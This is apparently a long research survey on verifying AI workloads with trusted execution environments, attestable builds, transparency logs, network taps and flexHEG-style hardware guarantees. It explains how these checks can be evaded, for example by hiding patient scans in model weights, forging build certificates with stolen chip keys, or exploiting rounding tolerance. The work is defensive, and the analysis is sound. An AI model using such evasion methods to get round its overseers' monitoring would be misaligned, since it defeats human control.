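Suppose the hospitals rely on a log instead of compiling the training program themselves. On Monday, the first hospital's software confirms that the chip is genuine, the developer's claim matches and the receipt is fresh, then releases the data key. The program trains overnight and stores scans in the model's weights. The developer collects the model on Tuesday. The following Monday, an auditor finds the lines of code that stored the scans.

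If the hospital has kept its records, it has strong evidence. The claim shows that the developer endorsed this binary, the receipt shows that the claim was in the log, and the attestation report shows that the chip loaded the binary for this job. The developer cannot claim it supplied a different program. It can still say that the lines were a mistake or that someone stole its signing key, and the log cannot show whether either explanation is true. If nobody stored the source and the binary where the developer couldn't delete them, the auditor has only a hash to examine.

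The hospital can refuse to release keys for the next job and sue for damages, but it cannot get the scans back, even by deleting the data key, because the developer has had the model for six days. Unlike a leaked card number, which a bank can replace, a head scan remains a record of the same patient for life.

An outside auditor also probably would not have read the script in this example. Millions of people use Apple's service, so researchers can earn money and a reputation by finding its flaws. Only two hospitals use the developer's training script, and nobody else has much reason to read it. If the hospitals audit it themselves after the job, they do as much work as they would have done in an advance review, but too late to prevent the leak.

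Deterrence depends on how likely the provider is to be caught and how much it would then lose. A large company with many customers and a valuable reputation has a lot to lose from one proven betrayal. A small developer about to run out of money may not be deterred, particularly if the scans are worth more than the company.

The argument from frequent updates is also weaker for a single training job. The parties can agree on fixed versions, take a few weeks to review them and start when everyone is ready. If somebody finds a flaw before then, the parties can postpone the job, whereas a public service would have to keep running or turn its users away.

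The log is a much better choice for the hundreds of clinics that later use the finished model. They would not review weekly updates anyway, and some of them could share the cost of an auditor. Scans sent before the discovery would still be lost, but an early discovery would protect all later ones. Clinics could also ask the developer to announce each version before using it, as deeglaze recommends for cloud firmware, with an exception for urgent repairs.

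In *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*, Russinovich (2026), a co-author of the 2023 proposal, also separates auditing from prevention. He presents code transparency as a way to know which software has had access to data. To stop a compromised service from sending data out, he adds a layer that controls its network connections. That layer would block a direct upload of the scans, but they could still leave inside the finished model.

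### Using the log alongside local compilation

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues allow for review before deployment, which they expect some users to require. The hospitals can therefore both compile the program themselves and use the log.

After compiling, each of the three parties could register a claim containing the hash of its manifest. The standard by Birkholz and colleagues allows several issuers to make the same statement about one piece of software to show that they agree. A registration policy could then reject the final approval for the job until all three claims are in the log. No party could later deny what it had approved. The claims need to contain only hashes, so the developer's architecture would stay private, though outsiders might learn when the parties were working on a new version.

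Each hospital would still have to compare the attestation report with its own hash, and not merely count the claims in the log.

The log would save the most work on the software that the hospitals share with thousands of other users. On a GPU server, this includes the operating system, the driver and the virtual machine's firmware. As deeglaze points out, anyone who reproduces a build can sign a claim saying so, and others who trust that person don't have to repeat the build. For example, a hospital could accept such claims about the firmware from two independent organisations and spend its own time on the training script, which nobody else is likely to check.

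## Compiling inside an attested machine

When an outside organisation signs a claim that it rebuilt a driver and got the same binary, the hospital has to trust that organisation, which can honestly make the claim only if the build is reproducible. Hugenroth and colleagues propose a method that requires neither trust in such an organisation nor a reproducible build. The build runs once inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a certificate containing the hashes of the source code and the resulting binary. Anyone who receives the binary can check the certificate almost instantly instead of repeating the build.

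### Two attacks between source and binary

Reviewing source code protects the hospitals only if the chip runs a binary compiled from that source. Attackers have exploited differences between source and binary at least twice in recent years.

In December 2020, news broke that intruders had compromised the build system of SolarWinds, which makes the network-monitoring software Orion. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* analyses the tool they installed there, and Schneier (2021) quotes its main findings in *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion*. The tool waited for an Orion build to start, then replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor. It also had safeguards to keep the build from failing, since a failure might have alerted the developers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the tool restored the original file after the compiler finished. The source repository never changed, so reviewing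 it would not have revealed the backdoor, which SolarWinds sent to customers in its own updates.

The attack on XZ Utils, a compression package, became public in 2024. Maintainers of such projects often generate some build files by hand and send packagers an archive of these files and the source code. The attacker added a malicious build file to the archive but not to the public repository. Packagers who built from the archive got a backdoor that exposed servers running OpenSSH, a program for remote login.

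Either attack could happen to an honest developer in the hospitals' project. If each hospital compiles the script itself, the hash of its build will differ from the developer's and expose the intrusion. SolarWinds has since adopted a similar check, and its *setting the new standard in secure software development* describes short-lived build environments, deterministic compilation and parallel builds whose results the company can compare.

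### The steps of an attestable build

Hugenroth and colleagues want to close the same gap with a single build:

1. A build service starts a fresh TEE from a public, open-source image, which the hardware measures. In the prototype, the image includes the compilers.
2. A small program in the TEE, here called the observer, starts a sandbox.
3. Software in the sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions, hashes them and reports the hash to the observer. At this point, no script from the repository has run.
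4. The observer stores the source hash and accepts no replacement. The build scripts then run inside the sandbox.
5. The sandbox reports the hash of the finished binary.
6. The observer requests a signed attestation report covering the image's measurement, the source hash and the binary's hash. This report is the certificate.
7. The service enters the certificate in a transparency log and destroys the TEE.

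The sandbox is necessary because compiling a project means running scripts that its authors wrote. The hardware measures the image only at start-up, so without the sandbox, a malicious script could replace the stored source hash with a harmless program's hash, and the hardware would sign the result. The observer can safely accept the binary's hash from the sandbox because the recipient will check it against the binary.

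A hospital using this method still reads the training script, but it doesn't need a compiler. It hashes the source it has reviewed and compares the result with the certificate. It then compares the certified binary with the one in the training machine's attestation report.

The hospital also has to read the build instructions. The sandbox may have internet access, so a build script could download a finished binary instead of compiling the source. The certificate would still be valid, because those instructions did produce that binary. Writing the hash of every download into the source prevents anyone from substituting a different file later, and copying all the code into the repository lets the build run offline.

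The source hash must also resist collisions, in which two different inputs produce the same hash. Arko and Asad (2026) point out in *Kettle* that Git, the usual system for storing source code, identifies snapshots with SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have found collisions. A dishonest developer could in principle prepare two snapshots with the same identifier, show one to the hospitals and compile the other. Hashing every file with a newer function would prevent this.

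Hugenroth and colleagues argue that their method would have exposed the SolarWinds intruders, because they would have had to alter the build image, which would have changed its measurement. This is convincing as long as intruders cannot alter the image before its makers publish the expected measurement. The argument about XZ is weaker, because although the method would have forced the attacker to put the malicious file in the repository, a reviewer would still have had to notice it there.

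Somebody must also check the build image itself. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend a reproducible build for the first image but leave it to future work. Arko and Asad do this in Kettle, their company's build system. Anyone can rebuild the image of a Kettle release and confirm its measurement, so every project that uses the release can rely on that one reproducible build.

However, Kettle has no inner sandbox yet. Arko and Asad treat the sandbox as extra protection, but the hospitals should insist on one because the developer, whom the hospitals distrust, writes the scripts that would run beside Kettle's recording software.

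### What the experiments and the proof cover

Hugenroth and colleagues deliberately chose difficult software. They built five packages that the Debian project had not managed to make reproducible, among them the text editor NeoVim and the network boot program iPXE. They also built the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and several smaller programs, without changing any source code. Switching a project to the system usually required changing fewer than ten lines of its build settings.

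Starting the TEE took about 42 seconds on average. The team compared an ordinary server with a TEE using either a standard sandbox or a hardened one, which intercepts every request from the build to the operating system. The table shows how long the compilation step took for five of the programs.

| Program | Ordinary server | TEE, standard sandbox | TEE, hardened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clang | 3,211 s | 3,784 s | 4,749 s |
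| Linux kernel (compiled with GCC) | 273 s | 279 s | 534 s |
| NeoVim | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |
| iPXE | 53 s | 49 s | 196 s |
| XZ Utils | 16 s | 15 s | 69 s |

Some small programs compiled faster in the TEE, probably because it keeps all files in memory. Building all the programs one after another took 14 per cent longer with the standard sandbox and 62 per cent longer with the hardened one. The paper's introduction gives "up to 68%" for the hardened sandbox, but one program, XZ Utils, took more than four times as long. The hospitals should still choose the hardened sandbox, because they compile only once per version and a few extra minutes hardly matter before a long training run.

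The prototype's dependence on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves is a bigger problem. These rely on Amazon's own hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and on cards outside the main processor. A hospital that treats its cloud operator as hostile gains little if that operator is Amazon and Amazon's system also signs the certificate. Hugenroth and colleagues expect the design to work on AMD's and Intel's TEEs too, and Kettle already uses both.

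The team also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. They modelled four kinds of attack: changing the code during the build, changing the output, using a doctored image, and passing off a copied repository as the original. Tamarin found a successful attack of each kind when the participants skipped the relevant checks, but found none when they carried out the checks.

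The proof assumes that the TEE works, that nobody can forge its reports, and that enough independent witnesses watch the log. The design also needs compilers and libraries that are free of malicious code. The proof covers only the messages that the components exchange, so it would not reveal a programming error that let a build script escape from the sandbox.

### Delegated builds

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues included a similar mechanism in their Code Transparency Service. A software provider signs and registers a policy that specifies a build task, its TEE configuration, the rules for checking the attestation and the form of the resulting claim. After that, even the untrusted cloud operator can start a build, for instance when a security fix comes out.

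The TEE creates a temporary signing key, includes the public half in its attestation report and compiles the code. It then signs a claim for the new binary and submits the claim, the report and the build log to the service. The service registers the claim only if the attested configuration matches the latest policy.

The team used this to build projects including OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and Triton, a server program for running trained models. The builds downloaded hundreds of packages and needed TEEs with 32 cores and 64 gigabytes of memory, but the team had to change only a few lines of the build files.

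A developer who could sign a new policy alone could specify a build environment that inserts a backdoor, so the hospitals in a joint project should require their own signatures on every new policy. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues also recommend deterministic build tools where possible, because an auditor can then repeat the build and prove it if the build service returned the wrong binary.

### Certificates about code that stays secret

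So far, the hospitals have been able to read the source code. If the developer keeps it secret, the program might copy their data out of the TEE, as *Double Blind Evals* (2026) warns. An attestable build doesn't solve this by itself, because it links the binary to the hash of source code they have never seen.

Compiling inside an attested machine can at least protect the developer from the machine's operator. In Kettle's confidential mode, the developer checks a new TEE's attestation report before sending the source code to the TEE over an encrypted connection. A hospital makes a similar check before releasing a data key. The developer can later prove to the hospitals that the build included a particular library, without revealing the other libraries.

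Imamura adds a second TEE, which runs automated tests on the secret source and signs the results. The two certificates have these main entries:

`build: (h_S, h_C, m_B)`

`audit: (h_S, h_C, A, V)`

Here `h_S` is the hash of the source, `h_C` the hash of the build settings and `m_B` the measurement of the binary. `A` stands for the settings of the audit and `V` for its results, and the hospitals see both in full. A hospital makes three checks:

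1. Both certificates come from genuine TEEs running the published build and audit programs.
2. `h_S` and `h_C` are the same in both certificates.
3. `m_B` matches the measurement in the attestation report from the training machine.

If all three succeed, the hospital knows that the running binary came from source code with the stated test results. The developer reveals no code, but the hospital could work out the contents of a short, predictable settings file by hashing likely versions until one matched.

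The certificate can cover anything a program can compute from the source, such as whether the code passed a type check or survived a day of testing with random inputs without crashing, but it cannot show that the code is harmless. One of the tests Imamura suggests checks whether confidential inputs can reach untrusted outputs, which would catch a program that writes scans to a public log. But the finished model also depends on the scans, so the test must either reject every training program or let a dishonest developer hide scans in the model.

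The developer can also run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. Imamura therefore wants the relying parties to prescribe the tests. Even then, the developer can revise its program until it passes, because it knows the rules. The prototype runs Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes, on a Python script and signs the result. It does not yet demonstrate the whole chain from secret source to running program.

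In *CACTEE*, Akkus and Rimac (2026) apply the idea to datasets and models as well as software. The owner uploads a confidential file and a public program that computes some property of the file. The program runs in a TEE without network access, and the resulting certificate contains the hashes of the program, the file and the output. The system can use a protected GPU for large jobs.

The team's examples, all with public files, included building a Linux kernel in 59 minutes, scanning a 3.8-gigabyte container image for known vulnerabilities in under eight minutes, and testing a language model against a benchmark in just over an hour. Certificates can record a computation's location and energy use, which nobody can establish afterwards, but the system only estimates both.

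The hospitals could use this to assure the developer about the data they contribute. For example, a certificate could show how many scans a dataset contains and how many have a diagnosis of bleeding. But in the Graphcore design, the developer could not confirm that a hospital later supplied the same dataset, because the chip's attestation report contains no hash of the data.

### Relying on the hardware twice

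A hospital that compiles the program itself relies on a TEE only while the program runs, but one that uses an attestable build also relies on a TEE for the reference value. If the build machine and the machine that runs the program use chips from the same maker, one flaw could make both the build certificate and the report about the running program false.

The second dependence can expose a hospital's scans even if the training machine's reports are correct, because the two machines may be in different places. The training machine might be in a guarded data centre that the developer cannot enter, while the developer compiles the program on a TEE in its own office. Imamura cites an attack that extracts the signing keys of current TEEs with equipment costing less than a thousand dollars. With such a key, the developer could certify any binary as the product of the agreed source, and an uncompromised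 training machine would correctly report that it was running that binary.

For this reason, Imamura wants a neutral party to host the build. The hospitals could enforce this by accepting certificates only from processors they know are in a particular data centre. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose this restriction for attestation in general.

Hugenroth and colleagues argue that attacks on builds are harder than attacks on confidential data, because many known attacks on TEEs only read secrets and a build of public code has none. To alter a binary, an attacker has to interfere while the build is running. This argument doesn't help a developer whose source code is secret, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who has stolen a signing key and can forge certificates at any time.

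After discovering a flaw, the parties can reject certificates from the affected machines and rebuild the program. This helps the hospitals only if the flaw is found before they release their data keys. Imamura notes that unless the build is reproducible, the new binary will probably have a different measurement, so the developer must replace the old one everywhere.

Cryptography could in theory replace the hardware. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) describes running the compiler in a virtual machine that turns every instruction and memory access into equations. This produces a mathematical proof that the compiler generated a particular binary from particular source code. Imamura considers general methods of this kind too slow for a full software build, because they take longer as the computation becomes more complex.

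### Three makers, one binary

The best reply to the objection is to use TEEs from several makers. Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the same reproducible build in three TEEs, for instance from Intel, AMD and Arm. A hospital accepts the binary only if all three certificates contain the same source hash and the same binary hash. If an attacker controls Intel's TEE and certifies a doctored binary, the other two certificates will contain a different binary hash and the hospital will refuse. The attacker would have to make all three TEEs certify the same false result, so the hospital needs only one of the makers to be trustworthy and doesn't have to know which one.

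This also improves on ordinary reproducible builds by independent organisations. Outsiders can't easily tell what machines those organisations use, and those machines might all have the same processor flaw.

How much the hospitals gain depends on whether the different makers' TEEs fail independently. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of defeating each TEE. If the chances are independent, the probability of defeating all three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A 1 per cent chance of a flaw that affects all three would raise the total risk to at least 1 in 100. TEEs from different makers can share flaws. Hugenroth and colleagues describe Heckler, a 2024 attack that used malicious interrupts to break the protection of both AMD's and Intel's TEEs until developers patched the kernel. The three builds would also share a compiler and probably the observer and sandbox software, so an error in any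 of these could produce three matching certificates for a bad binary.

Using TEEs from three makers also brings back the need for reproducible builds, which attestable builds were meant to remove. If a build includes the time of compilation in its output, three honest TEEs will produce three different binaries, each with a valid certificate, and the hospital cannot tell this from an attack. The five Debian packages are evidence that a single attestable build works where reproducible builds had failed, but they could not use the three-maker version because their builds are not reproducible. Hugenroth and colleagues tested their system only on Amazon's hardware.

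If the program's build is reproducible and the hospitals are allowed to see the source, they can compile it on their own computers and don't need a TEE for the build. Certificates from three makers are more useful to recipients who have no access to the source or the compiler, such as the clinics that later use the finished model. The arrangement still protects only the build, because the clinics' scans go to a machine whose attestation depends on the makers of its chips.

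## Checking the work without relying on one maker's chip

Hospitals and clinics can usually find a chip maker they all trust, but two rival states that want to check each other's AI programmes may not. Each would suspect the other state's chip companies of cooperating with that state's government, and a signature from a suspect chip is worthless as evidence. Cankaya designed a system for this situation at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

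### Why no chip may be acceptable to both sides

Suppose the United States and China agree to report every large model they train and to run only approved ones. Each would want to know what the other's data centres are computing, but neither would show the other its models or its customers' data.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) concludes that the biggest obstacle to using TEEs is that the hardware is hard to audit. TEEs otherwise seem well suited to this. The article points out that they are already on sale and that AI companies use them in private services, so the companies have a commercial reason to solve many of the problems a treaty would raise.

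Cankaya considers that obstacle close to insurmountable. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. One review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Attackers have also broken several TEEs in use. Cankaya therefore recommends giving very low priority to a processor that both states trust, and building the system so that each state has to trust only its own processor.

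A company could raise the same objection to a chip designed by a competitor, though it can at least take the competitor to court.

### Recording, recomputing and comparing

In the treaty example, the operator is the state that owns the data centre, acting together with its companies, and the verifier is the rival state. The system works as follows:

1. Optical splitters copy the traffic on every cable that connects a group of servers to the outside. Devices called network taps hash the copied traffic and send the verifier only the hashes.
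2. The operator receives the same hashes and recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the taps have sent nothing else.
3. The operator stores the traffic and lists what the machines were doing, for example that certain hashes belong to the answer to a certain request.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to bring the traffic behind them into an isolated audit room in its own data centre.
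5. The operator, the verifier and a third party each have a small cluster of computers in this room. Each cluster hashes the traffic again, compares it with the operator's list and repeats the computation.
6. The clusters compare their conclusions. If they agree, a short result leaves the room, and both states see it.

The operator fails the check if it cannot produce the traffic or if the traffic's hash is wrong. If the repeated computation gives a different output, the two states have to investigate, because the operator may have lied about the workload or its settings, or something may have malfunctioned. Nothing leaves the room if the clusters disagree.

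The clusters can use fast accelerators that nobody trusts. A small, simple computer gives the accelerator the inputs but not the output the operator claims, then compares the accelerator's result with the claimed output. Because the accelerator can't copy the claimed output, it has to do the calculation to get the right answer.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies the recording device in more detail. The device also replaces arbitrary values in the packet headers, such as starting sequence numbers, so that they cannot carry hidden messages. Neither state may choose the replacements, so the device uses a coin-flip protocol in which each side commits to a number before seeing the other's. Both sides then reveal their numbers, and the device derives the replacement from both.

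### What replaces the manifest and the attestation report

| Graphcore design | Cankaya's design |
|---|---|
| A job manifest, which the compiler writes before the job | The operator's list of what ran, with the settings needed to repeat it |
| An attestation report signed by the chip | Hashes from the taps, and a repeated computation with the same output |
| A reference value from each party's own compilation | The output that each side's computers calculate |
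| Key release after a successful check | No equivalent, because the check comes after the job |

The audit room tests the operator's list against the recorded traffic, so nobody has to take the list on trust. Both states do have to trust the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures around the machines. These parts contain no digital logic, and the simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Each state also has to trust its own computers and choose them so that they don't share a flaw with the others.

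The system also depends heavily on physical security. Cameras, sensors or guards must watch the cabling and everyone who enters, and inspectors must examine random samples of the equipment. The audit room needs the strictest protection because the verifier's computers handle the operator's secrets there, and leaking even a few bits could matter. Cankaya and colleagues leave the search for undeclared data centres to other methods.

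### Why identical binaries can give different numbers

Even an honest operator may get different results on a second run. Two machines can run identical binaries on identical inputs and still produce outputs that differ in the last digits. This problem is separate from the differences that arise when two parties compile the same source.

Computers store fractional and very large numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after every addition. The format bfloat16, common in AI, has eight binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The sum of 256, 1 and 1 then depends on the order:

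`(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256`

`256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258`

In the first line, 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds it down to 256. The same happens when the second 1 is added. In the second line, the small numbers are added together first, and their sum is large enough not to be lost to rounding. GPUs usually keep running totals in a 32-bit format with 24 binary digits, but that format has the same problem with larger numbers, such as when adding 16,777,216, 1 and 1.

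Each layer of a model adds up thousands of products. To save time, a GPU splits a long sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and combines the results. How it splits and combines them depends on the chip's generation, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of inputs it processes together. A GPU's software may choose a different routine when the batch size changes, whereas the compiler for Graphcore's chip fixes the batch size and the order of operations in the binary.

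In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested how much of this variation is random. Repeated runs on the same GPU model with the same software and settings gave results identical to the last bit, even on cards from different cloud providers. Nvidia's H100 and H200 also matched each other, but the older A100 differed from both. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, changed values inside one AI model by 1 to 5 per cent.

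The only true randomness came from atomic additions, in which parallel parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found them in certain routines for models with compressed weights.

In these tests, the number of other requests in a batch could change a result, but their content never did. Content can matter with other kinds of arithmetic. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured how batching affects embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Changing the batch size altered them by about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.0001 in 16-bit arithmetic. With a form of 8-bit arithmetic that adjusts its scale to each batch, the other texts in the batch could shift a result by up to 0.03, so an auditor would need the whole batch to repeat one computation.

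### Matching every bit

For a model without atomic additions, Cankaya concludes that anyone can reproduce the output exactly if the operator records five things:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights
- how the work was divided among the GPUs
- the versions of all software, including any custom routines
- the batch size at each pass through the model

Only the batch size changes while the model is in use, and recording it takes one number per pass.

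The verifier doesn't need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces their rounding on ordinary processors, and tested it on a model with 4 billion weights. In one part of the model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values for a text of 4,000 tokens. It also matched a complete pass through the model on an A100 for short texts. On the H100, Nvidia's software switched to a proprietary routine for one operation at 100 tokens, and about 38 per cent of the values differed. From 250 tokens on, all the values matched, with the H100's confidential mode on or off.

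The verifier can keep the cost low by checking a random sample. If a fraction p of the operator's records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

`P = 1 − (1 − p)^n`

If one record in a thousand is false, a verifier that makes 3,200 checks has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, and the size of the data centre hardly affects this. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and requests of 6,000 tokens, Cankaya calculates that three server processors could do these checks in a day. Imitating the GPU's rounding would take at least ten times as many, or about 30. Cankaya's most demanding case, with ten times as many checks and much longer texts, needs 275 processors without imitating the rounding and about 2,750 with it. The paper's summary figure of "tens to hundreds" is therefore too low for that case.

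An operator can also make its computation easier to repeat by using routines whose results don't depend on the batch size. Cankaya cites a 2025 version by Thinking Machines Lab that reduced throughput by about 20 per cent, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 model. EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* describes a commercial service that, by the company's own figures, produced matching output hashes in all 10,000 test runs, including runs on separate H100 servers, and increased delay by 1.8 per cent.

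*Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (2026) found that a small off-the-shelf accelerator for local devices returned identical embeddings at every batch size tested, without special software. However, the parties to a treaty might prefer routines whose output does depend on batch size, because the verifier could then use the output as evidence of how many requests the machine was processing at once.

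The evidence for training is weaker. Cankaya tested only finished models, and the backward pass of training often uses nondeterministic atomic additions. Leading developers already prefer deterministic substitutes because they make training more stable. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, for both training and inference. Matrix multiplication is most of the computation, but an auditor would also have to reproduce the remaining operations and the exchange of results between GPUs.

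### Accepting small differences

The alternative is to allow for rounding differences. *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks* (2025) proposes error limits for each model and type of operation, on the grounds that users rarely notice tiny deviations. It argues against having several providers run every computation and taking the majority result, because this requires too much computing for large models.

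*DiFR* (2025) treats the comparison as a statistical test. The verifier runs the agreed model on the recorded inputs and outputs, scores the discrepancy, and decides whether the provider followed the specification and the discrepancy is harmless rounding, or the provider changed something, such as the weights or their precision.

Any threshold for that score will produce some false alarms and miss some violations. Suppose an honest record fails one check in 10,000. With 3,000 checks a day, the chance of at least one false accusation on any given day is 26 per cent. A company could repeat the test, but a false accusation between nuclear powers is more serious. Cankaya wants the states to test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

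A test that tolerates the normal difference between two chips also misses some changes. In the experiments on bit-exact verification, Cankaya repeated work from an A100 on an H100 and compared that difference with the effect of changing a setting. Changing the compression format had an effect 21 to 27 times as large as the difference between the chips, which is easy to detect. Changing the batch size had about the same effect as changing the chip, so a tolerant test could not detect it.

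Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the audit room unnecessary. They prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing anything else about its secret inputs. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules.

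That would be enough for many agreements on the use of finished models. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has yet reproduced a GPU's exact rounding in one. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that no technical means of verification exists, so rules based on the amount of training computation depend on what developers report about themselves.

### A trusted chip that every side can inspect

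*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexHEG, a design that would keep a trusted chip but let all sides examine how it is designed. Each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler chip, the guarantee processor, which can read the data and instructions that enter or leave the AI chip. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secret keys and can also disable the AI chip permanently.

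The guarantee processor signs statements about the work, much as a TEE signs an attestation report. Several of these processors can combine their records into one statement, for example that a model's training used fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number. They can also enforce rules, such as making the AI chip stop working unless it gets a firmware update every three months. The participating states could require that an agreed number of them sign each update.

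IFP, an American think tank, supports this approach and argues that such checks are hard to make secure enough unless they are rooted in the hardware.

Because the guarantee processor is small and separate from the AI chip, its makers can publish the whole design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. Inspectors can then scan randomly chosen processors and compare them with the published design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, admit that suspicious states may still fear a subtle flaw in the design. To address this, rival blocs could develop the processor jointly and justify every design choice to each other. Alternatively, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every device would then contain both processors and lock if their outputs differed.

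The second remedy is close to Cankaya's principle of comparing results from computers that different sides trust. It removes the reliance on one maker, but both blocs still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the results. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

The two proposals overlap in another way. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) want the guarantee processor to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it could check samples of the calculation without sending any data out of the enclosure.

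### What has been built

By late 2026, parts of both systems exist, but neither is ready for a treaty.

Network taps are ordinary commercial equipment, and stock exchanges use them to record trading. The recording device that Cankaya and colleagues describe is still a specification, but they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. The closest existing device for cleaning packet headers is a reprogrammed network switch from Rice University, and Cankaya thinks a treaty would need purpose-built hardware. The program that imitates GPU rounding works and its code is public, but Cankaya has not optimised it for speed.

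Engineers have also begun testing a way to supplement the taps by proving that a machine's memory contains nothing undeclared. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey reports on experiments by the company Amodo Design in which the verifier sends a starting number, and the machine uses it to calculate enough values to fill its entire memory. The verifier then asks for values at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them, so the machine must have stored them. If the values fill the memory, there is no room for anything else.

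The team overwrote more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. From tests on H200 hardware, they estimate that the process would take about 43 minutes for one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system. Including the tray's disks could take more than 24 hours, which is too long for frequent checks.

Petrie and Aarne mentioned one flexHEG prototype in April 2025. It monitors a chip's power consumption from the outside, so it cannot read the data as a full guarantee processor would. They hoped flexHEG would be deployed at large scale by 2027. But they estimate that AI chips with built-in processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old chips in leading AI development after a manufacturer starts work, so 2027 looks unrealistic for that design. Adding a device to existing servers would be faster. They call the network card a strong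 candidate because data moving between servers already passes through it and operators can replace it with another maker's card.

### Which agreements each could verify

| | Recording and recomputing | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier receives | Hashes, and a short result for each sample | Signed statements about the work |
| Main danger to secrets | The verifier's computers in the audit room | A hidden flaw in the guarantee processor or enclosure |
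| Acceptable cost | Below 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1% | 1–2% normally, 5% if regulation requires it, 20% with high-level political support |
| Time to deploy | Weeks or months, on existing servers | Years if built into new chips, less if added later |
| When it can act | After the work | Before, during or after |

The figures for cost and for the first system's deployment are the designers' targets. As an example, Aarne and Petrie say duplicate parts from two blocs might raise the cost from 5 to 10 per cent.

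FlexHEG is better suited to limits that states can define in advance, such as a ceiling on training, a ban on moving chips to another country, or a rule that a model may run only on approved machines. It can stop violations of these limits before they happen, but it cannot detect how people use a result. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for vulnerabilities, where the chip does the same work whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

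Cankaya's system keeps a record of individual requests and answers, so it could help verify compliance with rules about use, such as a ban on covert influence campaigns. The states can also search old records again with better software. Somebody has to decide what counts as a violation, and Cankaya proposes using AI models to read the samples. Those models would need to resist attempts to mislead them. Monitoring training would be harder than monitoring use, because the taps would have to cover either a much larger group of machines or the very fast links between them.

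Recording and recomputing would be the better choice for a treaty that had to start within a year, since it can use existing servers and doesn't require the rivals to agree on a chip. A treaty that had to prevent violations would need something like flexHEG.

The two hospitals could not replace their TEE with Cankaya's system. It hides the operator's data from a rival state, but the operator stores all the traffic in readable form, including any scans. Sampling is also designed to find repeated violations, whereas even one leaked batch of scans would be a serious loss. If one record in a million is false, 3,000 random checks have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including it.

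After training in a TEE, the hospitals could still check the finished model by recomputing a few randomly chosen steps in a second TEE from another maker and comparing the weights bit by bit. This would require deterministic training, saved checkpoints and software that reproduces the first chip's rounding. The check could reveal that the first machine had departed from the agreed program, but the hospitals would have to trust a second chip with their scans.

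## Whether separate compilations can produce identical binaries

The compile-and-compare rule works only if honest parties get the same binary from the same source. If their binaries often differ by accident, a hospital can't tell whether a mismatch comes from a dishonest developer or from something harmless, such as a different date that a colleague's computer wrote into a file. The other proposals depend on this less, because they don't require every party to compile the program.

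### Why honest builds differ

Two builds of the same source code can produce different binaries because the result can also depend on details such as the date, the computer's name or the order in which the disk lists its files. The Reproducible Builds project helps programmers remove such influences. Its guide *Adding build variance* accepts that everyone may need the same compiler and dependencies (the other software a program uses). The date, language settings, user's name and number of processor cores should not affect the binary, but they often do.

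| Cause | How two builds come to differ | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the current time into its output | Give every tool one agreed date, through the variable `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` |
| File paths | The binary contains the name of the folder where someone compiled it | Build in a folder with the same name |
| File order | A tool packs files in the order in which the disk lists them | Sort the files first |
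| Parallel builds | Several cores work at once and finish in a different order | Fix the order in which results go into the binary |
| Random identifiers | The compiler invents names for internal parts | Supply a fixed seed |
| Embedded signatures | Only the holder of the private key can sign | Keep the signatures in separate files |
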